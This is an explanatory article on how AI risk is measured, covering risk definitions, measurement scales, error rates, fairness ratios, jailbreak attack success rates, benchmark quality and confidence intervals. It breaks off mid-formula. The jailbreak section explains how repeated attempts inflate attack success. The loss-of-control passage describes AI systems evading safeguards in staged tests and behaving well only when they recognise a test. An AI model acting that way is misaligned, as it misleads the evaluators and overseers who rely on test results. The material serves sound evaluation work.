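# Quantitative and qualitative risk metrics in AI evaluation, and how to state their caveats in different jurisdictions

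## What is a risk metric, and what makes it quantitative or qualitative?

AI evaluation is the testing of artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do and what harm they might cause. The evaluator, the person or body that runs the tests and reports on them, may work for the company that built the system, a government institute, or a hospital considering buying it. A risk metric expresses how large a risk is in a form that other people can use. It may be a number, such as 7 harmful answers per 1,000, or a word, such as "low" or "critical". Some evaluators give a written argument instead. NIST's *Measurements for Information Security* (2020), a short glossary from the US standards agency, defines a metric to include both measured values and other assessment results, so it can be a word or a number as long as it helps someone track progress or make a decision.

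The conclusions a reader can draw from a risk metric depend on whether it is quantitative or qualitative. A hospital can multiply a rate of 7 per 1,000 by the number of answers it expects to give, but it cannot do this with a rating of "low". Regulators and courts in several countries may also read the same report under different laws on how much risk is acceptable, so the evaluator has to state what the metric leaves out.

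### Risk, hazard and capability

Specialists have struggled to define "risk." In a 1996 talk quoted in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the risk researcher Stan Kaplan recalled that one of the first things the Society for Risk Analysis did was set up a committee to define the word. After four years, the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly.

Kaplan's own definition is the one that many later writers start from. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*. Each scenario gets a probability, *p*, and a measure of damage, *x*, and the risk is the complete list of these triplets:

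R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

They also added a last line, "other", for scenarios that nobody has thought of. It gets a probability like the rest, and the analyst always has one piece of evidence about it, namely that no such scenario has occurred so far. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies the definition to AI and defines AI risk as the combination of the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse and the severity of the outcomes.

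A common shortcut is to multiply probability by damage, which gives the expected loss. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, expresses this in euros per year when the damage is measured in money. Kaplan and Garrick thought the shortcut misleading. Suppose one AI system causes a loss of $1,000 every year without fail, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a loss of $1 billion. The expected loss is $1,000 a year in both cases, yet few people would run the two systems with the same precautions. Kaplan and Garrick therefore preferred a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. The curves of two designs can cross, in which case neither is simply riskier. In the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) list expected loss among several possible risk metrics, but warn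 that none of these is the risk itself and that expected loss is informative mainly when the population is large.

A hazard is a source of danger, whatever its likelihood. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, while crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth carries a small one. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applied the same distinction to a language model. Her example of a hazard is the model writing biased text that harms some groups more than others. She turned it into a risk by adding a severity ("critical") and a likelihood ("occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10).

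Capability, meaning what a system can do, also differs from risk. The two are easy to confuse in AI because most tests measure capability. A typical test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model may do very well on a benchmark of hacking tasks, but the number of break-ins that follow depends on who can use the model, what they want, and how well their targets defend themselves. Touzet and colleagues therefore classify capabilities as sources of risk, and test scores as inputs to a risk model that estimates the probability of harm.

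### Four scales of measurement

Whether arithmetic on a metric makes sense depends on how the numbers were assigned. The standard account, Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), proposes several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers would lose no information.

| Scale | What the numbers carry | Harmless changes | Arithmetic that makes sense | Example |
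|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Membership of a class | Any swap of labels | Counting cases, finding the commonest class | Type of harm: 1 for privacy, 2 for injury |
| Ordinal | Order | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | "Low", "moderate", "high" |
| Interval | Order and equal steps | A new unit, a new zero | Differences, mean, standard deviation | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates |
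| Ratio | Order, equal steps and a true zero | A new unit | All of these, and ratios | Dollars lost per year, hours of downtime |

Counts and probabilities are a special case of the ratio scale in which the unit is fixed as well as the zero, so any relabelling of the values changes what they mean. Stevens later called these scales "absolute", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*.

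The ordinal row matters most for risk ratings, which put risks in order but don't measure the gaps between them. An average of ratings therefore depends on the numbers chosen as labels. Suppose an evaluator rates two AI systems on two risks each. System A gets one "low" and one "high", and system B gets "moderate" twice. With labels of 1, 2 and 3 for low, moderate and high, both systems average 2. With 1, 2 and 10, A looks worse, averaging 5.5 to B's 2. With 1, 5 and 6, B looks worse, averaging 5 to A's 3.5. Multiplying ranks, as people often do with a risk matrix (a grid of likelihood against severity), has the same weakness.

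Stevens did not want to ban such averages. He noted that they often lead to fruitful results and are wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal, so he asked for caution. Some statisticians object even to that much restriction. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that designers of statistical software were using the four scales as a guide while ignoring old criticisms of them and decades of progress in data analysis. Their complaint is a reason not to treat the table as a strict rule, but it does not justify using an average when the choice of labels can reverse the ranking of two systems.

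A number can also belong to one scale as a count and to a weaker scale as an indicator of something else. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, even though 60 is twice 30. Similarly, a system that scores 80% on a benchmark has given twice as many correct answers as one that scores 40%, but it does not necessarily have twice the ability, and there is even less reason to think it is twice as dangerous.

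### One chatbot in three forms

A quantitative metric is a number with a stated unit on which arithmetic is meaningful. By NIST's test, its values also keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment that produced them. A qualitative rating is a word or rank that orders risks without showing how far apart they are. Paté-Cornell (2025), a specialist in risk analysis, describes the results of a qualitative assessment as adjectives, such as "small" or "bigger than" some other risk. A semi-quantitative rating is a rank on a scale where each level has a numerical range. The UK's product safety regulator, OPSS (2021), lets assessors express the probability of harm in any of these forms. They may give a figure from 0 to 1, a term such as "high", or a term together with a figure, such as "very high" for more than 50%.

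Usage of these terms varies in borderline cases. NIST counts any scale of representative numbers as semi-quantitative, even if the numbers have no meaning in other contexts. A score of 4 out of 5 with no explanation would qualify, though it is no more useful to a reader than the word "high".

In an invented example, a hospital group wants to offer patients a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. An evaluator asks it 2,000 typical questions, and doctors judge 14 of the answers harmful, a rate of 7 per 1,000. This rate is a quantitative metric. If the chatbot gives 50,000 answers a month, the hospital can expect about 350 harmful ones, provided that real patients ask similar questions. If a new version lowers the rate to 3.5 per 1,000, the hospital can say that the rate has halved.

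The evaluator could instead report the rating "occasional" and define it as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 answers. The hospital could still estimate that it would get between 50 and 500 harmful answers a month. But a new version whose rate rose from 2 to 9 per 1,000 would keep its rating, while one whose rate rose from 9.9 to 10.1 would not. The report also has to give the range alongside the word, because Khlaaf's "occasional" goes up to 1 in 10, so the same label can have an upper limit ten times higher in one report than in another.

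In a written judgement, the evaluator might report that 11 of the 14 harmful answers concerned doses for children, and predict little harm where a pharmacist checks each answer before the patient sees it but serious harm where parents consult the chatbot alone at night. The hospital can't multiply this judgement by 50,000 to estimate a total, but it can get an idea of where the danger lies and what to do about it, which neither the rate nor the band provides.

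*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses both quantitative and qualitative metrics. In July 2026, the researchers asked each of five public chatbots 60 questions about painful nerve damage from diabetes. They classified 28 of the 300 answers (9.3%) as unsafe or potentially unsafe. The rates for individual chatbots ranged from 5% to 15% (3 to 9 answers out of 60). Two of the researchers then gave each of the 28 answers a qualitative rating of minor, moderate or major.

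The 9.3% depends on judgement as well. Five reviewers read every answer, and an answer counted as unsafe only if there was a specific and plausible path from it to changed behaviour, delayed care, misuse of a medicine or product, or preventable injury. The reviewers agreed closely (0.874, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the figure is not one person's opinion, but a looser rule would have produced a higher rate. The study counted answers and did not follow patients, so the 9.3% is not the share of users who come to harm.

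### Chance, ignorance and cases without a number

A chatbot may give different answers to the same question because these systems usually pick each word partly at random. Specialists call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty. The evaluator may also not know whether the test questions resemble the ones patients will ask. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and more research can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but be quite unsure of that figure because they have too little data.

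Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as lack of knowledge depends on the analyst's model. A coin toss is the usual example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. *It's all in your head* (2026) goes further and treats all uncertainty as personal, so that one probability can describe it whatever its source.

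That view works well for a single event. Suppose an evaluator knows that one chatbot gives 10 harmful answers per 1,000. A second chatbot gives either none or 20 per 1,000, and the evaluator considers the two rates equally likely. The probability that the next answer is harmful is 1% for both. Over 50,000 answers, however, the first chatbot will give about 500 harmful ones, and the second will give either none or about 1,000. More testing would soon show which rate the second chatbot has, but would add nothing for the first. If a report gives only "1%", the hospital cannot see this difference between the chatbots. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for how often something happens over many trials and "probability" for the analyst's confidence about it, so an analyst can state a probability for each possible frequency. Touzet and colleagues consider lack of knowledge the larger part of the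 uncertainty about advanced AI, because historical data are scarce and developers cannot fully explain how their own systems work.

In some cases, it may be impossible to give a likelihood at all. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest. The difference is whether a group of similar cases exists. An insurer can count how many buildings of a certain type burn down in a year, but a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has too few similar cases to count. Knight thought that cases could fall anywhere between these extremes, and he accepted that business people do estimate a probability in cases like the manufacturer's and act on it.

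Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) argue in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that many AI risks are hard to quantify. For example, they write that we may know AI systems can help with certain cyberattacks without being able to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. Kaplan and Garrick would still ask for a number, because they think probability is needed precisely when data is scarce. They define probability with a lottery. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence you have that you will draw number 632 or lower. You can have the same degree of confidence about a one-time event.

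Evaluators can count a chatbot's harmful answers, and another team can repeat the count and find the figure wrong. There is no similar set of cases to count when estimating the chance that AI-assisted hackers will shut down a national power grid within ten years. Such an estimate may honestly state someone's belief, but because readers cannot check it by counting, they need to know whose belief it is and what evidence that person had.

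### Estimate and threshold

Suppose the hospital now asks whether 7 harmful answers per 1,000 is safe. Aven and colleagues define "safe" as without unacceptable risk, so the answer depends on what risk people will accept, which more testing cannot settle. The UK National Fire Chiefs Council's *Glossary of risk-related terms* defines an acceptable risk as one that most people would be expected to consider insignificant and adequately controlled. The rate of 7 per 1,000 is an estimate of how large the risk is. A risk threshold is the level of likelihood and severity above which somebody refuses to accept a risk.

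The hospital might accept up to 10 harmful answers per 1,000 where a pharmacist checks each one, and no more than 1 per 1,000 where parents use the chatbot alone. An estimate of 7 per 1,000 would then pass in the first setting and fail in the second. More testing could change the estimate, but the limits depend on the law, on what the chatbot is good for, and on what patients would do without it. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a rational person takes a risk only for the benefit that comes with it. Even a small risk becomes unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely, or if a cheap measure would reduce the risk. Deciding what risk to accept therefore means choosing among options, which is why Touzet and colleagues leave the level of tolerance to policymakers.

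AI companies do not always state both the harm and its probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the policies in which developers of the most advanced models set out how they will handle severe risks. One developer defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It uses this definition to set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards, but it does not state what probability of such harm it would tolerate. The review scores the framework at 10% on this point. An evaluator who could estimate the yearly probability of severe harm from that developer's models would have no figure in the framework to compare it with.

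## Which metrics suit which AI risks?

Even if every developer stated how much risk it would tolerate, evaluators could not always produce a risk estimate to compare with that limit. The US Department of Homeland Security had this difficulty when it tried to quantify the risks of natural disasters and terrorist attacks. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found only the department's natural-disaster methods adequate for making decisions. It noted that analysts of floods and earthquakes have large sets of data, a partial understanding of the physics, and decades of experience checking their methods. The most serious terrorist attacks, by contrast, are rare or have never happened, and terrorists look for weak points, so every new defence changes the likelihood of an attack somewhere else.

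The contrast suggests five tests of whether a risk can bear a number, and they apply to AI as well:

- A record of past events: the evaluator can count how often the harm has happened in similar conditions.
- Observable harm: somebody notices the harm and can trace it to the system.
- Repeatable trials: the evaluator can run the same test many times and see how much the results vary.
- An agreed unit of harm: people who disagree about the system still count the harm in the same way, for example in deaths, dollars or missed diagnoses.
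- No adversary who adapts: nobody changes their behaviour to get round the test or the safeguards that follow from it.

People may still put a number on a risk that fails one of these tests, but the number will either be based on somebody's belief or cover only part of the risk. This can happen even in a field with good data. The committee's example was the river delta east of San Francisco, where an earthquake could break old levees, let in salt water and cut off the delta's water supply to Los Angeles for up to nine months. Nothing like this has happened before, and the committee thought the risk nearly as hard to analyse as terrorism.

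A harm with no recorded cases can still occur. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that an analyst who relies only on observed frequencies may assign a probability of 0 to any harm that is absent from the data. A company that assesses its own system could then lower its apparent risk by collecting less data.

| Risk | Result on the five tests | Metric | What the metric leaves out | Qualitative evidence needed |
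|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | Often passes all five | False positive and false negative rates | The cost of each error and who bears it | Review of individual errors; how staff use the output |
| Unfair treatment of groups | Good records and trials; disputed unit | Selection-rate ratio; error rates for each group | Why the rates differ; whether the right people were selected | Reasons for the selection criteria; accounts from applicants |
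| Bypassed safeguards | Repeatable and observable; attackers adapt | Attack success rate | Untried attacks; how dangerous each answer is | Transcripts of successful attacks; open-ended attempts by specialists |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Patchy or no record; attackers adapt; money is a usable unit for many cyberattacks | Uplift in controlled trials; modelled yearly loss | Attackers' intentions; how defenders respond | Attack scenarios; expert judgement with reasons |
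| Loss of control | No record of the worst cases; the system may recognise a test | Rate of forbidden behaviour in staged tests | Behaviour outside the staged situations | A structured safety argument and criticism of it |
| Harm to rights or democracy | Harm often hidden; no agreed unit; many events happen only once | Number of people affected; ranked severity | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Legal analysis; accounts from the people affected |

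### Error rates

A system that makes yes-or-no decisions can make two kinds of error. In a false positive, it reports something that is not there, and in a false negative, it misses something that is. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the system flags. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it misses.

Suppose a hospital tests a tumour-detection system on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a tumour. The system misses 8 of the 100 and flags 45 of the 900 healthy scans, so its false negative rate is 8% and its false positive rate is 5%. These two rates are more useful than the system's overall accuracy of 94.7%, because a system that never flagged anything would be right on 90% of these scans and would miss every tumour.

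This risk passes all five tests. Hospitals have old scans to test the software on, later biopsies show who had a tumour, and tumours do not change in response to the software. A bank's fraud detector has the same two error rates, but fraudsters change their methods once it starts catching them, so last year's rates may no longer hold.

Most such systems give each case a score and act on those above a chosen cut-off, called the operating threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more tumours but also causes more false alarms, so the evaluator needs to report both rates together. A hospital could bring the false negative rate to zero by flagging every scan. Neither rate measures the consequences of an error, which might be a second scan for a healthy patient or a year's delay in treating cancer. Doctors should also look at the 8 missed scans one by one. If all 8 came from the same old scanner,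 the hospital can fix the problem without changing the software.

### The selection-rate ratio

Suppose an employer's AI system for sorting job applications selects 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another. The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 0.67. Under US guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind these guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

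The ratio is 0.67 whether each group has 50 applicants or 1,000, but the evidence is much weaker with 50. In the smaller sample, the system selected 15 people from one group and 10 from the other. If both groups had the same chance of selection, luck would produce a gap at least this wide about 30% of the time. Two more selections from the second group would have raised the ratio to 0.8. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the system selected 300 and 200, and luck would produce such a gap less than once in a million times. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if luck would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, so only the larger sample gives a significant result.

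The guidelines allow for this sampling error. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as evidence of a disadvantage if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice. With 10,000 applicants in each group, for example, the difference between selection rates of 30% and 28.5% is statistically significant, although their ratio is 0.95. Whether that gap matters in practice is a question of judgement. An evaluator should therefore report the number of applicants and the number selected in each group alongside the ratio.

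Readers need the selection rates as well as their ratio. Rates of 30% and 20% have a ratio of 0.67, and so do rates of 3% and 2%, but the gap is ten percentage points in the first case and one in the second. The ratio also depends on whether it compares selections or rejections. In the first case, the system rejects 70% of one group and 80% of the other, and the ratio of those rates is 0.875.

None of these figures shows why the groups differ, so the evaluator has to find out what the system rewards. If it marks applicants down for gaps in employment, for example, it will tend to reject people who stopped work to raise children, and somebody has to decide whether the job justifies the penalty.

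### Attack success rate

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and users look for ways round the refusals, known as jailbreaks. In red teaming, specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and they often report an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this rate as the fraction of attacks that a judge considers successful, but adds that in practice it is usually the fraction of goals achieved. A tester may make hundreds of attempts at one goal, such as getting instructions for building a phishing website.

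The number of attempts can change the result more than the quality of the attack does. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. One published comparison reported that a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of goals and an older one on 31%, but it used the best of 392 responses per goal for the new method and a single response for the older one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. They tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. An earlier study that tried each request once had reported 31%, and the best jailbreak in that study had reached 88% with about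 50 attempts.

The judge, who may be a person or another AI model, also makes errors. On average, the measured rate equals

(true rate × share of harmful answers caught) + ((1 − true rate) × false positive rate)

In one of their examples, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured attack success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different errors on each system. It catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Evaluators who compare systems therefore need to check the judge's errors on each one separately.

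Some test requests are not harmful. One set of supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues also examined ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, and found that answering only one of them would clearly break the rules.

Even a careful measurement covers only the attacks that somebody tried, and real attackers switch to others when an attack stops working. Red teamers can partly make up for this by looking for new attacks without calculating a rate. A single transcript is enough to prove that a weakness exists and to show how dangerous the answer was.

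### Misuse and loss of control

An evaluator needs more than the failure rate of an AI system's safeguards to estimate how likely someone is to use the system to build a weapon or attack a network. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and reports problems with every source of evidence. Benchmarks mainly show that a capability exists. Incident reports often leave out what part AI played. Experts can fill some gaps, but they struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from.

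An uplift study avoids some of these problems. The evaluator gives the same task to people with and without the AI system and measures how much more those with it achieve. Jackson and colleagues expect such studies to become more important because, as attackers adopt AI, baseline attacks made without it will be harder to find. But a study with recruited volunteers cannot measure how many people want to carry out an attack.

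Multiplying risk factors together is also unreliable when attackers can react to defences. Security analysts often treat risk as threat times vulnerability times consequences. The National Research Council rejected this formula for terrorism because attackers prefer targets that are both weak and valuable, which makes the three factors depend on one another. An analyst who ignores these reactions will overstate the benefit of a defence if terrorists switch targets, and understate it if the defence deters them from attacking. Similarly, an analyst will overstate the benefit of a safeguard on one AI model by ignoring attackers' ability to switch to another.

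An estimate can still be worth attempting. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that a forecast containing a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, while numbers make it easier to see where experts disagree. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers help identify the steps of an attack where AI makes the most difference. They also warn that quantifying an estimate does not make it more accurate, since it can only be as good as its assumptions.

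The case for quantitative metrics is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because there are more past attacks to learn from and many of the losses are financial. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses benchmark results to estimate the risks of cyberattacks. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), methods from the insurance industry work well for risks with an obvious monetary cost but can miss harm that arises when several risks interact. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals during an epidemic would be an example.

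Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. Evaluators can stage a situation in which a system could evade a safeguard, repeat it a thousand times and count how often the system evades the safeguard. But the system may adapt to the test. Participants in the workshop worried about evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise a test. If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, a low rate of forbidden behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

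JASON, a group that advises the US Department of Defense, concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a model that predicts rare events which have never happened. It recommended studying smaller, testable parts of the problem. For loss of control, for example, researchers can tell an AI system to hide a forbidden action and measure how often a monitoring program catches it. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can bring together such results and the reasons they matter. Jackson and colleagues regard safety cases as a complement to risk models, because a safety case is not meant to cover every risk or produce a probability.

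### Rights and democracy

The EU's AI Act applies the usual measure of risk, probability combined with severity, to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Injuries and financial losses are often visible, but people may never find out that a company has misused their data. The harm may also be a fear of speaking freely, which leaves no record.

Harm to fundamental rights has no agreed unit. In its assessment of the Act's likely effects, the European Commission said it could not quantify the impact on these rights, at least not in money. Courts do sometimes award a sum for such harm. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. Awards like this can be added up, but the total does not show that 1,000 such transfers do as much harm as any other wrong compensated at €400,000. Gasiola and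 colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead, much as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case.

Probability is ambiguous because it depends on what the evaluator counts as the event. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously misleading a voter in any one conversation. Over a million conversations, it would mislead about ten voters, and it would almost certainly mislead at least one. A company that wants a low risk rating could report only the per-conversation figure. Gasiola and colleagues recommend giving estimates under more than one interpretation.

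Even these estimates cover only part of the harm to democracy. An evaluator can count a chatbot's false statements about an election, but cannot rerun the election without the chatbot to see whether the result changes. Interviews with voters and election officials may reveal damage to public trust that the count misses, although they cannot prove that the chatbot caused it.

### How good are benchmarks as evidence?

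Many of the numbers evaluators report come from benchmarks, most of which do not measure the severity of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinctions, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 relied on their designers' judgement, used labels from an AI model or gave no reason. In 166 of the 210 (79%), the only or main result was a pass or fail rate, so a mildly rude answer and instructions for a weapon could each count as one failure.

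Yu and colleagues also found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) tested only risks that researchers had already identified, and that 143 (68%) used single exchanges instead of longer conversations. They classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative, but a few classification errors would not explain such a large imbalance. A good score on such a benchmark is evidence about known failures in short exchanges, so evaluators need other evidence about new risks or longer conversations.

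In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined how easily 26 popular benchmarks, some for safety and others for general ability, could lead users to a wrong conclusion. They listed 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 ways to reduce the risk. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, scores each benchmark out of 100 on each of five qualities: coverage, clarity, consistency, correctness and longevity. All 26 benchmarks had significant weaknesses in at least one of them.

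Longevity was the most common weakness, with 24 of the 26 scoring 28 or less. Academic researchers usually publish their test questions so that others can repeat the work, but developers can then train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Scores rise even if the models haven't improved in ways that matter to users. This is a mild form of the problem with adversaries, so an evaluator should state when a benchmark's questions became public. Keeping the questions secret helps a benchmark last longer but makes its results harder for outsiders to check.

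BenchRisk's scores depend on expert judgement. McGregor and colleagues calculate them by multiplying estimates of severity and likelihood. When five of them scored the same benchmark separately, they reached only moderate agreement (0.53, where 1 is perfect). Members of the team had also helped to create three of the 26 benchmarks, including AILuminate, which ranked first. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the list of failures, which readers can check against a benchmark's documentation.

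## How uncertain is a measured score?

Any score is an estimate, because even a well-made benchmark contains only some of the questions people might ask, and a system may answer the same question differently the next time. The hospital group's evaluator found 14 harmful answers among 2,000, or 7 per 1,000, but another 2,000 questions of the same kind might have produced 9 harmful answers, or 20. The group was willing to accept up to 10 per 1,000 where a pharmacist checks each answer, so it needs to know how much the result could have varied by chance.

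### Standard errors and intervals

The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error. For a rate *p* from *n* independent trials, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With a rate of 0.007 and 2,000 questions, the standard error is 0.0019, or 1.9 per 1,000. In large samples, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the evaluator can add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval. Here, the interval runs from 3.3 to 10.7 per 1,000. The estimate is below the hospital's limit of 10, but the upper end of the interval is above it. More questions would narrow the interval, but because *n* is under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many questions.

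The 95% describes the method, not any single result. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows such intervals around several models' success rates at writing working attacks on software flaws.

### Small samples

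The simple formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate when there are few failures or few successes. Gu and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 60 health questions, and the best chatbot gave 3 unsafe answers, a rate of 5%. The formula gives an interval from −0.5% to 10.5%, although a rate cannot be negative.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error is calculated from that possible true rate. The interval runs from 1.7% to 13.7% for 3 unsafe answers in 60, and from 4.2 to 11.7 per 1,000 for the hospital's chatbot. The evaluator would need about 4,300 questions, with the same share of harmful answers, to bring the chatbot's upper end below 10 per 1,000.

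The worst of the five chatbots gave 9 unsafe answers out of 60, or 15%, which was ten percentage points more than the best. If all five had the same true rate and their results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of about nine points between the best and the worst on average. The results are therefore weak evidence about which chatbot is safest.

Small samples are even more misleading when the evaluator wants to predict repeated use. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that succeeds at a task 95% of the time has a 77% chance of succeeding in all of five trials. An evaluator who sees those five successes may estimate its success rate at 100% and expect it to succeed 60 times in a row, but the chance of that is 0.95^60, or about 5%.

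*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) measured this problem on three datasets. With five trials per task, plain estimates of repeated success over 60 attempts were off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average. The researchers cut the error to between 1 and 7 points by first estimating how success rates were distributed across all the tasks. But on two of the datasets, the plain estimates were more accurate when there were at least as many trials as attempts in question.

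### No failures at all

When an evaluator sees no failures in 1,000 trials, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the system could never fail. A short calculation gives a more useful answer. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at the 95% level is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

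(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, no failures in 1,000 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The hospital would accept at most 1 harmful answer per 1,000 when parents use the chatbot alone, so an evaluator would need 3,000 answers with no harmful ones to show that the chatbot meets this limit.

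An evaluator needs about three million trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. One failure in those three million would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in a million, and allowing for one failure takes about 4.7 million trials. Few evaluators can run that many. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day in a system used a million times a day.

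The trials also have to be independent and similar to real use. If a system always gives the same answer to a question, asking it three million times provides no more evidence than asking it once.

### Correcting for an automated grader

A person who read one answer a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to check three million answers. Evaluators therefore often use another AI model as a grader, and the grader makes errors of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the measured attack success rate applies to any rate that comes from such a grader, and an evaluator can solve it for the true rate:

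true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of a chatbot's answers as harmful. The corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. The correction is large because most answers are harmless. Out of 1,000 answers, about 35 are harmful, and the grader catches 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 965, or 48 answers, so more than half of its 80 flags are false alarms.

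The correction widens the interval relative to the estimate. With 1,000 answers, the simple 95% interval for the observed rate is 6.3% to 9.7%. After correction, it is 1.6% to 5.5%, so the upper end is more than three times the lower end.

Even this assumes the evaluator knows the grader's error rates exactly. If the 95% specificity came from a check of 200 harmless answers, its own interval runs from 91% to 97%. The corrected rate would be 5.7% if the specificity were 97%, and zero if it were 92%. With only 80 flagged answers, it may be better for people to read them all, along with a random sample of the answers the grader passed.

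The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the EU, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Human review can also reveal faults unrelated to the grader's usual error rates. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a test of whether language models steer home buyers by race. When the testers reviewed the raw data by hand, they found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

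### Related questions

The formula for the standard error also assumes that each answer is a separate piece of evidence. The hospital's 2,000 questions might cover 200 medicines, with ten questions about each. If the chatbot has the wrong maximum dose for one medicine, it may give several harmful answers for the same reason. When questions come in groups of *m*, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

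√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

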